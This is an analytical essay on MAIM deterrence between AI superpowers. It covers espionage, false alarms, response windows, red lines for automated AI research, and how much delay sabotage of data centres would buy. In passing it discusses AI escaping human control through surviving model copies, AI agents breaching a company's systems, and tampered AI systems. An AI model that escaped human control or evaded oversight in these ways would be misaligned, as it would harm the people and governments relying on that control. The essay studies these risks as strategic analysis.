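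### Intent and espionage

Companies are fairly open about their long-term goals. Arnold notes that the main American ones all say they are aiming for superintelligence or AI with broadly human-level abilities, while the leading Chinese ones speak of making China the world leader in AI by 2030. But these statements don't show when a company will let its AI take over research, or what its government would do with a large lead. Leaders can change their minds about both in a single meeting, long before anyone could build or buy anything a satellite might photograph.

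So a rival needs spies to learn about intent, and probably about activity too. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a messaging service that many companies use, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Spies could also get physical access to the hardware. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes data centres where many companies rent space in the same building. These shared data centres hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, and a Chinese tenant could be inches from an American company's servers. A technician who regularly visits the building could plant a listening device or swap a part for one that sends information elsewhere.

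*America's Superintelligence Project* similarly warns that parts made in China could contain hidden means of surveillance or sabotage before they reach an American data centre. It says that moving their production to the United States would take years. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the project's researchers heard of one attack on a top American company's data centre in which intruders stole intellectual property. They also heard of an unsuccessful attack on a component at a similar site that could have shut the site down for months.

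An October 2026 incident gives a more precise idea of what an intruder can reach. Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours. Cathedral said its agents had reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for such tests. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

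In the other incident, on 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and the accusation alone is not evidence that a foreign government was involved.

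There is no evidence in either case that anyone obtained a model. But a rival doesn't need the model to find out whether a recursion has begun. It would learn more from staff messages and executives' conversations, which also seem easier to reach than the weights. If a startup can read internal messages within a day, as Cathedral says, Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that a superpower could do it too.

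China could watch an American leader in AI fairly well, but the United States might know much less about a Chinese one. Arnold thinks Chinese AI companies are much harder to infiltrate, because they work closely with a government that faces few limits on watching its own people. China can also use what Americans find out about their own companies. In 2025, photographs from a flight that campaigners arranged over xAI's Memphis site showed 35 gas turbines, when the company had permission for 15. The only advantage Arnold sees for the United States is that Chinese companies publish so many of their models, and it would lose that advantage if they began keeping the best ones private.

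### Arnold's four problems and the DeepSeek surprise

Arnold believes these limits could ruin MAIM by causing a state to miss a real bid for superintelligence or to attack because of an imaginary one. In his example of the second mistake, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to sabotage what they think is a superintelligence project, but China is building a national cloud-computing service. He gives four reasons why such mistakes are likely.

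Arnold first argues that states may watch the wrong things. Hendrycks and colleagues focus mostly on computing power, chips and data centres, but a new algorithm, a new model design or a way to learn from less data could matter just as much. Arnold's evidence is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It was close to the best American models but took much less money and hardware to build. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to a Cipher Brief article that Arnold quotes. The article suggested that American intelligence had done only initial research on the company.

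The failure was embarrassing because DeepSeek had put an early version of R1 online in November 2024. American agencies could have tried it, so they seem to have lacked interest more than access. They would presumably pay closer attention now. But a secret project would be much harder to detect than R1, which the world learned about because DeepSeek released it for free. R1 also showed a follower catching up, which is less alarming than a leader getting too far ahead to catch.

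Even after the release, outsiders couldn't agree on what had gone into it. DeepSeek said it had used only the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China. In written testimony to Congress in 2025, the policy analyst Gregory Allen asked whether that was true. He had found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that smugglers were bringing in H100s in large numbers by early 2024. Americans had underestimated either DeepSeek's engineers or its hardware, depending on whether the company was telling the truth. A government judging whether a rival was about to pull ahead would want to know which, because an advance in algorithms could soon be used on every chip in the country.

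Arnold's second problem is that espionage and inspections take time, and a breakthrough could be over before analysts agreed on what they were seeing. Because both sides would know this, each might be tempted to attack on weak evidence.

The third difficulty is that development is spread out. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, many of them at several sites, and a rival has to be watching whichever one reaches superintelligence first. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that officials could still track dispersed training. Only a few very rich companies could afford to build many small data centres, so officials could follow their chip purchases, and cloud providers already know who rents large amounts of computing. Such records help a government keep track of its own companies, but a foreign rival would have to steal them.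 Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help once development becomes less centralised, but Arnold objects that these tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late.

His last problem is that spying can itself cause a crisis. MAIM depends on each side tolerating the other's spies, but the same access that shows how far a rival has come also lets a spy steal its methods or prepare to sabotage it. An engineer who finds an intruder in the network can't easily tell which the intruder intended. Each side would also have good reason to spread false information that made its progress look slower. This problem makes the first one harder to fix, because analysts can count data centres from orbit but would need people or software inside the laboratories to follow new algorithms.

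### What MAIM's defenders reply

Hendrycks's main answer is that a recursion would be too large and too slow to miss. The evidence on inputs partly supports him, because a rival would probably know where the chips were. But the Navier–Stokes example suggests that the rival might not know what the chips were being used for. His case therefore depends mostly on spies and on how many people would have to know about the recursion. A company that had handed its research to AI would need fewer people to run it, so fewer people could reveal it.

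Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence rather than a flaw in MAIM. In their view, frightened governments would misjudge each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and its stabilising measures would at least reduce the danger.

Giving up MAIM would not make rivals any easier to observe, but deterrence depends more on observation than an ordinary race does. A government can race while knowing almost nothing about its rival, simply by going as fast as possible. To deter the rival, it has to persuade the rival's leaders that it would notice a recursion. If they think they can hide one, the threat of sabotage will do little to deter them.

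### Threats and inspections

Inspectors inside the data centres could answer many of these questions, but Abecassis thinks the plan to win inspections through threats is circular. Suppose China tells the United States that it will sabotage any recursion. The United States will take the threat seriously only if it believes that China could detect one. China wants inspections because it can't reliably detect a recursion from outside, but that inability may leave its threat too weak to persuade the United States to accept them.

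Abecassis suggests that China could tie its threat to something it can observe. It could threaten to attack other American assets if the United States refused to admit inspectors, since everyone could see a refusal. He considers this unprecedented and close to blackmail, and says states would need to examine anything they learned this way very carefully. He would rather set the red line earlier, at activities visible from outside, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. This would sacrifice some of the benefits of AI, because the same chips are also used for ordinary work.

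Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can start with each state's own spies and grow into a system of inspections later. This makes deterrence less dependent on inspections, because a threat can work without perfect detection. If American leaders thought China had an even chance of discovering a U.S. recursion, they might prefer inspections to the risk of sabotage. A country with nothing to hide would also have reason to let inspectors in, since they could help it avoid a mistaken attack. But it might want to keep them out because they could steal its methods or learn which sites to attack. Until inspections began, both sides would rely on the kind of evidence that produces false alarms.

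### How often an alarm would be false

Rare events produce many false alarms even when the warning sign is quite good. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has begun a recursion. It then learns that the rival's leading AI researchers have stopped publishing, one of the signs Barnett and Scher suggest watching for. Suppose also that this happens in 80% of cases where a recursion has begun and in 10% of cases where none has. (All three numbers are made up for illustration.) In 1,000 such situations, the government would see the following:

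| | Researchers stop publishing | Researchers keep publishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion has begun | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No recursion | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The sign appears 135 times, but only 40 of those cases are real recursions, so the chance that an alarm is real is about 30%. That is six times the chance before the sign appeared, but an alarm is still more likely to be false than true. The government would also miss 10 of the 50 real recursions.

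A second sign of the same quality would raise the chance that the alarm was real to 77%, but only if it was independent of the first. Signs often share a cause. A company worried only about theft might stop its researchers from publishing, withdraw its best model from sale and move its servers to a guarded site. An analyst who counted these as three separate warnings would be far too confident. Secrecy also makes a sign less reliable when it does appear. If the rival hid its work so well that the sign appeared in only 40% of real cases, the chance that an alarm was real would fall to 17%.

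The starting estimate matters just as much. A government that already put the chance of a recursion at 20% would raise its estimate to 67% after seeing the same sign. Two agencies with identical evidence could then give their leaders opposite advice, and the more suspicious one would be more likely to call for an attack.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a threat works only if holding back makes an attack less likely. In this example, a country that never starts a recursion still has a 10% chance of setting off the alarm each time its rival checks. If the rival checked every three months and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within two years would be 57%. A government that expected its rival to accuse it eventually, whatever it did, would have less reason to hold back.

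## How long a rival needs to respond

Governments can reduce false alarms by checking a warning before they act on it, but the leader's project keeps advancing while they check. They have to finish within the response window, which runs from the first usable warning to the point at which sabotage can no longer stop the leader. A response goes through five stages:

1. Somebody notices the sign and sees that it might matter.
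2. Analysts assess whether a recursion has really begun.
3. Leaders decide whether to attack, and how.
4. Hackers, agents or armed forces carry out the attack.
5. The attack takes effect and slows or stops the research.

Sabotage can stop the leader only if these stages together take less time than the response window. The last stage can be slow. A missile destroys a building at once, but hidden damage, like the damage Stuxnet did to Iran's centrifuges, builds up over months.

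### An illustration

As an invented example, suppose a rival takes four weeks to notice a sign, four to assess it, two to decide and two to carry out an attack that works immediately. The table compares this 12-week response with three possible windows.

| Response window | Time left after a 12-week response | Further attempts possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | None, as the attack comes 9 weeks too late | 0 |
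| 6 months | 14 weeks | 1 |
| 2 years | 92 weeks | 11 |

With a three-week window, the rival would need a red line that the leader visibly crosses more than nine weeks earlier. Faster weapons would hardly help, because even an instant attack would save only two weeks.

The last column affects how a rival would use the escalation ladder. Each further attempt would take eight weeks: four to find out whether the last attack worked, two to decide and two to act. A six-month window leaves time for one more attempt, so a rival that expected to need several might skip the mild ones.

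A rival's window to respond can be much shorter than the recursion. If a recursion took six months, but the rival got its first usable warning in week 15 and the leader could protect itself by week 18, the rival would have three weeks to act. In the earlier model of leads, a three-month lead and a tenfold speedup produced a gap of two years' ordinary progress after ten weeks. A rival that needed 12 weeks to respond could not prevent that gap, even if it were warned on the first day.

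A rival could save time by planting malicious software in the leader's networks years ahead and deciding beforehand what would justify using it. The time needed to assess the leader's progress is harder to shorten. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that existing ways of measuring them are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could easily disagree about which of them was ahead. In the earlier example of false alarms, a government that didn't wait for a second sign would be attacking when there was a 30% chance that the recursion was real.

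Evidence also goes out of date faster during a recursion. If the recursion sped up research tenfold, an attack based on an eight-week-old report would hit a project that had since made 80 weeks of progress at the normal pace.

### Why the window closes before superintelligence

Mazarr argues that a side that reaches superintelligence before an attack arrives could prevent the attack, and so would have "a veto power" over its rival's threat. But the leader may not need superintelligence for this, only AI that is good enough to protect the project.

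A saboteur who works through computer networks depends on software flaws that the defender hasn't found. AI is already good at finding them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software during the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme to secure such software. Fixing flaws has since become slower than finding them, so a leader's networks wouldn't become safe immediately. But a leader that used its best AI to strengthen its own defences early in a recursion could close many of the routes a rival had spent years preparing.

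Missile defences would take longer to put in place than cyber defences, because they have to be built and installed. Cyberattacks may therefore stop working well before physical attacks do. A rival that responded late could be left with only the most violent options, whereas the escalation ladder relies on trying the mild ones first.

The leader could also copy its models, which are sets of files, to sites the rival doesn't know about. Destroying the original data centre would then destroy the leader's chips but not its AI. A leader that expected an attack could probably make the copies within days. Sabotage would be less effective after that, though not useless, because the copies need chips to run on. If the hidden sites have few chips, the rival can still slow the recursion by destroying the large, visible data centres. But if the rival mainly fears an AI that escapes human control, even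 a few surviving copies could leave that danger in place.

### Al Kibar and Cuba

Governments have faced similar deadlines before. In 2007 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building near Al Kibar. In 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba.

| Stage | Al Kibar | Cuba |
|---|---|---|
| The project begins | About 2001 | Mid-September 1962, when the first missiles arrive |
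| Decisive evidence | Early March 2007, photographs from inside the building | 14 October, photographs from a U-2 spy plane |
| Assessment | By mid-April, Israel is showing its evidence to the White House | 15 October, analysts identify the missiles, and President Kennedy hears the next morning |
| Decision | 5 September, Israel's security cabinet approves a strike | 20 October, Kennedy settles on a naval blockade |
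| Action | Just after midnight on 6 September | 24 October, the blockade begins |
| Result | Aircraft destroy the reactor that night | 28 October, the Soviet leader Khrushchev agrees to remove the missiles |
| From decisive evidence to result | About 26 weeks | Two weeks |

In the Syrian case, noticing the reactor was by far the slowest stage. American analysts had seen the building in satellite images but couldn't tell what it was, because the Syrians had hidden the reactor's distinctive shape behind false walls and a false roof. Israel learned it was a reactor only when its agents copied photographs from a Syrian official's computer.

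Deciding whether to attack took most of the next six months, while the attack took one night. Israel asked the United States to bomb the reactor, and President Bush declined on 13 July. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, partly because they hadn't found a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. Israel's deadline was the reactor's start-up, since bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material. That deadline would have passed long before Syria could have built a bomb. Similarly, a leading AI project might become safe from attack long before it produced superintelligence.

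A response as slow as Israel's would use up all of a six-month window. Israel was also slow to attack Osirak. Its cabinet approved the strike in October 1980, and the aircraft flew in June 1981.

The Cuban crisis moved much faster. Its thirteen days ran from 16 October, when Kennedy saw the photographs, to 28 October. Analysts could identify the missiles within a day because they knew what to look for. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, had already passed on technical manuals for that type of missile. The United States also had ships and aircraft close to the island.

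In 1962, about a month passed between the arrival of the first Soviet missiles in Cuba and the U-2 flight that found them. American officials had kept U-2s away from western Cuba for much of that time because they feared losing one, and American intelligence agencies had concluded in an official estimate on 19 September that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles on the island. By the time the blockade began, American analysts believed some of the missiles were ready to fire. Kennedy probably could no longer order an air strike without risking a nuclear reply, and his generals couldn't promise to destroy every missile anyway.

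The two cases suggest that carrying out an attack is rarely the slow part. They also show that a government can get through the later stages in two weeks if it knows exactly what it has found and has its forces in place. It isn't clear that either condition would hold for an intelligence recursion. Nobody has seen one, so a rival would have no manual to compare it with. Even a rival that knew a company's AIs were doing its research might not know what the company's government meant to do with the results. Bush had a similar doubt about Syria, even though he had photographs of the reactor's interior.

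Both targets also stayed much the same while governments deliberated. The reactor's defences did not improve between March and September. Neither case involved an attack on a nuclear power's own territory, as a strike on an American or Chinese data centre would. Syria had no nuclear weapons, and Kennedy chose a blockade and a deal over an attack when facing the nuclear-armed Soviet Union.

There is also some selection bias in these examples, because in both somebody noticed in time. By contrast, the United States learned of the Soviet atomic bomb too late to prevent it, from radioactive dust that one of its aircraft collected days after the first test in 1949.

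Governments might deliberate faster by handing more of the analysis to AI, but they might regret a quick response. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who warns that an AI built to assume that leaders act rationally might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that officials on both sides avoided. They also warn that fear of a disarming strike, even if unfounded, could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

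### Where to draw the red line

A government can't do much about how fast an intelligence recursion goes, so its main choice is when to start responding. Hendrycks proposes the start of the recursion as the red line. One of his paper's three authors stressed, in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, that this line restricts an *application* of AI. A state could therefore build AI capable of fully automated research and use it for other things without provoking anyone. Companies and governments can accept this line more easily because it leaves plenty of room for ordinary business. But a company that already has the AI and the chips could begin the forbidden use overnight.

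Abecassis wrote for MIRI that reacting to the deployment of such systems is therefore "as late in the game as one could possibly react". A rival that waits until the recursion begins has only as long as the recursion lasts to respond. He also thought gradual automation would allow "salami slicing", a problem familiar from Ukraine and Taiwan, because no single step would clearly justify an attack.

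Abecassis considered moving the line back to the point where AI becomes capable of automated research, whether or not anyone uses it that way. But AI companies improve their models in broad ways, so a new model that is the best in the world at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended it. A line based on research ability would also cover many commercial models, although Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the benefits of AI. Abecassis therefore preferred lines based on chips and data centres.

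Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat can deter without a precise line, but they accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work. They treat exact lines as one tool among several, along with deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks. They also think precision can be a weakness. Their example is tax law, which they say is especially fragile and is one of the few areas of law that avoids flexible terms such as "reasonable".

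Ambiguity about the red line may well make a leader more cautious, but it does little to help a rival that is short of time. The rival's officials have to agree on whether the leader has crossed the line, and they may need more than two weeks. Mazarr and his colleagues at RAND thought the lack of an obvious moment to attack would make MAIM a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other almost to the point of paranoia. However, a rival that has never named an exact line can attack early without breaking a commitment.

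Hendrycks and Khoja's stronger answer is that inspections could support earlier lines. Inspections would also speed up the response. If they cut the time for noticing and assessing to one week each, the 12-week response in the illustration would take six weeks. That is still three weeks longer than a three-week window, so states would need both inspections and an earlier line.

Researchers who work on automating AI research are also divided about red lines. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, most from leading companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they split over whether red lines were a good way to deal with it. One called a red line "the dumbest possible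 supervisor but the most trustworthy". They also raised the problem that the more exactly someone defines a line, for instance as a test score, the less it has to do with the danger. Another researcher said that early lines could block useful work, while late ones would be "useless when you actually need them".

The participants were discussing red lines for companies and regulators, not triggers for sabotage, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. But a badly chosen red line would do more harm under MAIM, because a government that sets one too early may start a conflict over a harmless project, while a regulator that does so loses some useful research.

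### How much AI research is already automated

The gap between AI-assisted and fully automated research was wide when Hendrycks and colleagues published their proposal in March 2025, but it has since shrunk a great deal. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose from 26% to 76% in six months. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

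AI can also run some research projects. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

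Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked various models for a better next step. Mythos Preview beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model from November 2025. This shows that the models are improving, but not that Claude has better judgement than the staff, since the test only included moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

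OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar findings. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Technical primer* that, as of 30 November, AI systems proposed and tested their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities and judged the results.

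No company is known to have crossed the proposed line, but the line has become much harder to locate. People at the same company can already describe it differently. Anthropic writes "We are not there yet" about AI that fully designs its own successor. Its researcher Evan Hubinger, quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, called recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" a "present phenomenon". Both statements are reasonable, but a foreign analyst who intercepted only the second might raise the alarm.

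The share of work that AI does is not a reliable guide either. At OpenAI's August ratio, agents accounted for about 76% of all working hours. At 30 agent hours for every human hour, they would account for 97%, and people could still be setting every priority. Moving from there to full automation might only require managers to stop reviewing the agents' plans. (An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, so these shares are a poor measure of who contributes more.)

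A company might also become dangerous to rivals without crossing the line. In one of the futures that Anthropic describes, people still set the direction of research while AI does nearly everything else, and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, this would still be AI-assisted research. A company could also meet a literal definition of a recursion without threatening anyone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did not expect fully automated AI research in 2026. But in *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) thought that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, and that the first demonstration would probably use a model well behind the frontier.

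Public statements by AI companies have made part of a rival's task easier. In July 2026, senior figures from several of them signed a statement, which Clark reprinted, saying that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". A government that takes this seriously can start assessing and planning now, without waiting for a sign that recursive self-improvement has begun. OpenAI also thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

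But published figures arrive late. Until June, OpenAI's agents had worked fewer hours in total than its researchers. By mid-August the agents were working three times as many hours as the researchers. OpenAI published these figures on 6 September, so a rival relying on them would have learned of the August ratio about three weeks late. That delay is as long as the shortest window in the illustration.

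## How much delay sabotage buys

Even if a rival responds within its window, its attack has to achieve something useful. The rival could stop the leader's project, slow it down, or steal the leader's model to narrow the gap while the project continues. These outcomes gain very different amounts of time, and much depends on what the rival does with its own AI afterwards.

### Stopping, slowing and stealing

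In the earlier example, the leader is six months ahead and its recursion speeds up progress tenfold. Three months into the recursion, the leader is at level 30 and the follower at −3, so the gap is 33 months of ordinary progress. Suppose the follower's sabotage now stops the leader's research completely, but the leader keeps its models. The follower needs three months to reach zero at the ordinary pace. If it then starts its own recursion, it reaches level 30 in another three months, catching up six months after the attack. Without a recursion, it needs 33 months to catch up.

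A halt therefore restores the balance quickly only if the saboteur runs the kind of recursion it attacked to prevent. A government that considers any recursion too dangerous would have to keep the leader stopped for nearly three years or accept being behind. If it ran its own recursion instead, it would find it hard to stop at parity. One week after catching up, it would be more than two months of ordinary progress ahead, and the former leader would then have a reason to attack.

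Even these figures overstate the effect of sabotage, because they assume that the leader stops making progress. If the leader's human researchers continued at their ordinary pace, a follower with its own recursion would need almost seven months to catch up, and a follower without it would never catch up. Most real attacks would also have only temporary or partial effects. The table compares several outcomes, all starting from the 33-month gap.

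| What the attack achieves | If the follower runs its own recursion | If the follower abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the leader permanently | Draws level after 6 months | Draws level after 33 months |
| Stops the leader for 3 months | Stays 30 months of ordinary progress behind | The gap is back to 33 months within 10 days of the restart, and keeps growing |
| Halves the leader's speedup to fivefold | Draws level after 12 months | Falls behind by another 4 months of progress every month |
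| Steals the leader's latest model | Draws level at once and stays there | Draws level at once, then falls behind by 9 months of progress every month |

Each month of delay takes a month off the leader's time lead over a follower with its own recursion, so a six-month halt would erase that lead. A temporary halt is nearly worthless to a follower that abstains from recursion, because the leader makes up for three lost months in ten days.

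Theft looks best in the table, but that result assumes the follower has enough chips to run the stolen model as well as the leader does. Theft also doesn't stop the leader's recursion, so it doesn't help a government that mainly fears an AI escaping human control.

The tabletop exercises that Abecassis described for MIRI resemble the third row, except that sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either. He called the result stable. In the model, if mutual sabotage held both recursions to a fivefold speedup, the gap would peak at 30 months of ordinary progress instead of 60. So sabotage might make a lead less dangerous even if it stops neither side. But Abecassis doubts that it would deter anyone, because a state that expects to dominate the world will probably accept a delay.

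### Iran's nuclear programme

Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known case of software destroying machinery. In 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet had broken about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. MIRI's essay puts the damage at about 11% of the machines the worm could have affected. Iran soon replaced the broken centrifuges, and its output of enriched uranium kept growing.

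Officials in the Obama administration nevertheless thought that the wider cyber campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, as David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in 2012. Outside experts were sceptical. Both sides could point to the same production figures, because the delay depends on how fast Iran would have expanded without the worm, which nobody could observe. A government that had sabotaged a recursion would have the same difficulty. If the leader's AI kept improving, the government might be unable to tell whether the attack had failed or had prevented much faster improvement.

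Abecassis thinks this kind of attack would be harder against AI chips because different organisations run them, the hardware varies, and operators could switch the machines off if they noticed the damage spreading. If a saboteur corrupted a training run instead, the developers might well notice, since they track a model's performance closely, and could go back to the last good version. In a recursion that sped up progress tenfold, three weeks of lost work would equal seven months of ordinary progress, but the leader could redo it in another three weeks.

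Secret sabotage can waste even more time if the victim stops trusting its own equipment. According to Sanger, Iran posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw because it no longer trusted its instruments. An AI company that suspected tampering might have to recheck months of results, and could not safely give that job to an AI that the attacker might have altered.

In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Estimates of the delay varied enormously:

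| Who gave the estimate | Estimated setback |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked preliminary assessment | A few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months |
| The Pentagon, in early July | One to two years |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe | Years to rebuild several key facilities |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Many years |

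These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because some concern rebuilding whole plants and others concern getting a few centrifuges running. Iran also had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade, and after the strikes inspectors could not confirm where it was. If that stockpile survived, Iran would not have to repeat much of its enrichment work. Copies of a leader's models would likewise preserve work done before an attack. The time needed to rebuild a data centre is therefore a poor guide to how soon the leader could resume its research with saved models and other chips.

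Hendrycks and Khoja use American action against Iran as their example of pre-emption, but they don't estimate how much time such action gains. Within nine months of the June strikes, the United States and Israel were attacking Iran again. A state that sabotages a rival's AI projects might also have to keep attacking, and a nuclear-armed rival would be much less likely than Iran to tolerate that.

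The length of the delay depends on the victim's determination as well as the damage. Syria never rebuilt the reactor at Al Kibar, whereas Iraq responded to the bombing of Osirak by starting a larger, secret weapons programme. A government that believed superintelligence would decide its future would probably behave more like Iraq, and it would have far more money than Iraq had.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

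On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, in what American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. Drones struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, and they were not trying to stop a superintelligence project.

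*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the attacks interrupted banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software. The American military was running an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected it.

Amazon's forecasts for the repairs got worse. In early March it expected a "prolonged" recovery, and at the end of April it said restoring operations would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). On 15 September, more than six months after the strikes, it announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. (A zone is one or more data centres designed to keep working if another zone fails.) InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability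 Zones* (2026) explains that the damage in Bahrain extended across several zones and was more than Amazon had designed its backup arrangements to withstand.

*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and that putting out the fires caused further water damage. In September the company was still working on replacing the infrastructure and had given no date for restoring its services.

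The strikes put Amazon buildings out of use for over half a year, but most customers resumed work much sooner. They moved their work to other regions, using backups or whatever data they could still copy, as Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports. Customers who had kept everything in one place fared worst.

An AI leader would find it harder to move than a bank would. A bank's records and software can run on a small number of ordinary servers, but a recursion might occupy most of a company's best chips, and few companies have a second set idle. The American Security Project notes that demand for AI computing already exceeds supply. But a leader could take chips from its paying customers, and a government that saw the project as vital could requisition other companies' chips.

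In a second series of attacks, in October, Ukrainian drones put out of action three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company that provides cloud services across the country. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the attacks as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centres. One of the Yandex sites was in Vladimir, east of Moscow, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*. The attacks support the claim that data centres are hard to defend, even deep inside a nuclear power, though Ukraine had years of practice and was attacking a neighbour.

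### A few large sites or hundreds of targets

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state could not easily bury its largest data centres, and that protecting them would slow it in the race. A leader that expected a recursion in 2027 or 2028 might have to start one before they were protected. Some governments may try burial anyway. The UAE began to consider underground data centres after the Iranian strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

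Mazarr and his RAND colleagues object that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The reader who defended *Superintelligence Strategy* in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay saw much less of a problem, because there were still few frontier data centres. The number of targets depends on what the attacker wants to stop. Ending a country's AI progress might well require hundreds of strikes, but interrupting one company's recursion might take only a few.

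A rival that starts by attacking a few sites could soon have to attack many. If a company has ten equal sites and uses two for its recursion, a rival could destroy those two, but the company could move the work to two others that had been serving customers. The rival would have to destroy nine of the ten sites to leave the company with less computing power than its recursion had been using, and even then the company might rent more. Other companies in the same country might also be only a month or two behind.

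A recursion may be easier to spread across sites than an ordinary training run. Thousands of copies of an AI researcher can run in different buildings because each copy needs relatively few chips and little contact with the others. Training a large successor model usually requires many chips exchanging data constantly, which favours big sites. An attacker that destroyed the biggest sites might therefore delay the next generation of models while the current generation kept searching for better algorithms elsewhere.

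New chips would also replace the lost ones. Suppose deliveries are doubling a company's stock of chips every year and continue as planned after an attack. If the attack destroys a fraction f of the stock, the stock returns to its old size after log₂(1 + f) years. Losing 11% of the chips, the share of centrifuges that Stuxnet damaged, sets the company back by less than two months. The delay is seven months if it loses half its chips and eleven months if it loses 90%. Losing all of them sets it back only a year, because by then it would have received as many chips as it originally had.

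That calculation probably makes recovery look too easy. Replacement chips need buildings and electricity, and according to the American Security Project, about 60% of the data centre capacity planned in the United States for 2027 was stalled in May 2026. An attacker could also stop the chips from being delivered. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years matters more than their claims about buildings, because the stock of chips would not recover at all during a blockade. A blockade might also hurt the attacker's own AI companies if they bought from the same factories.

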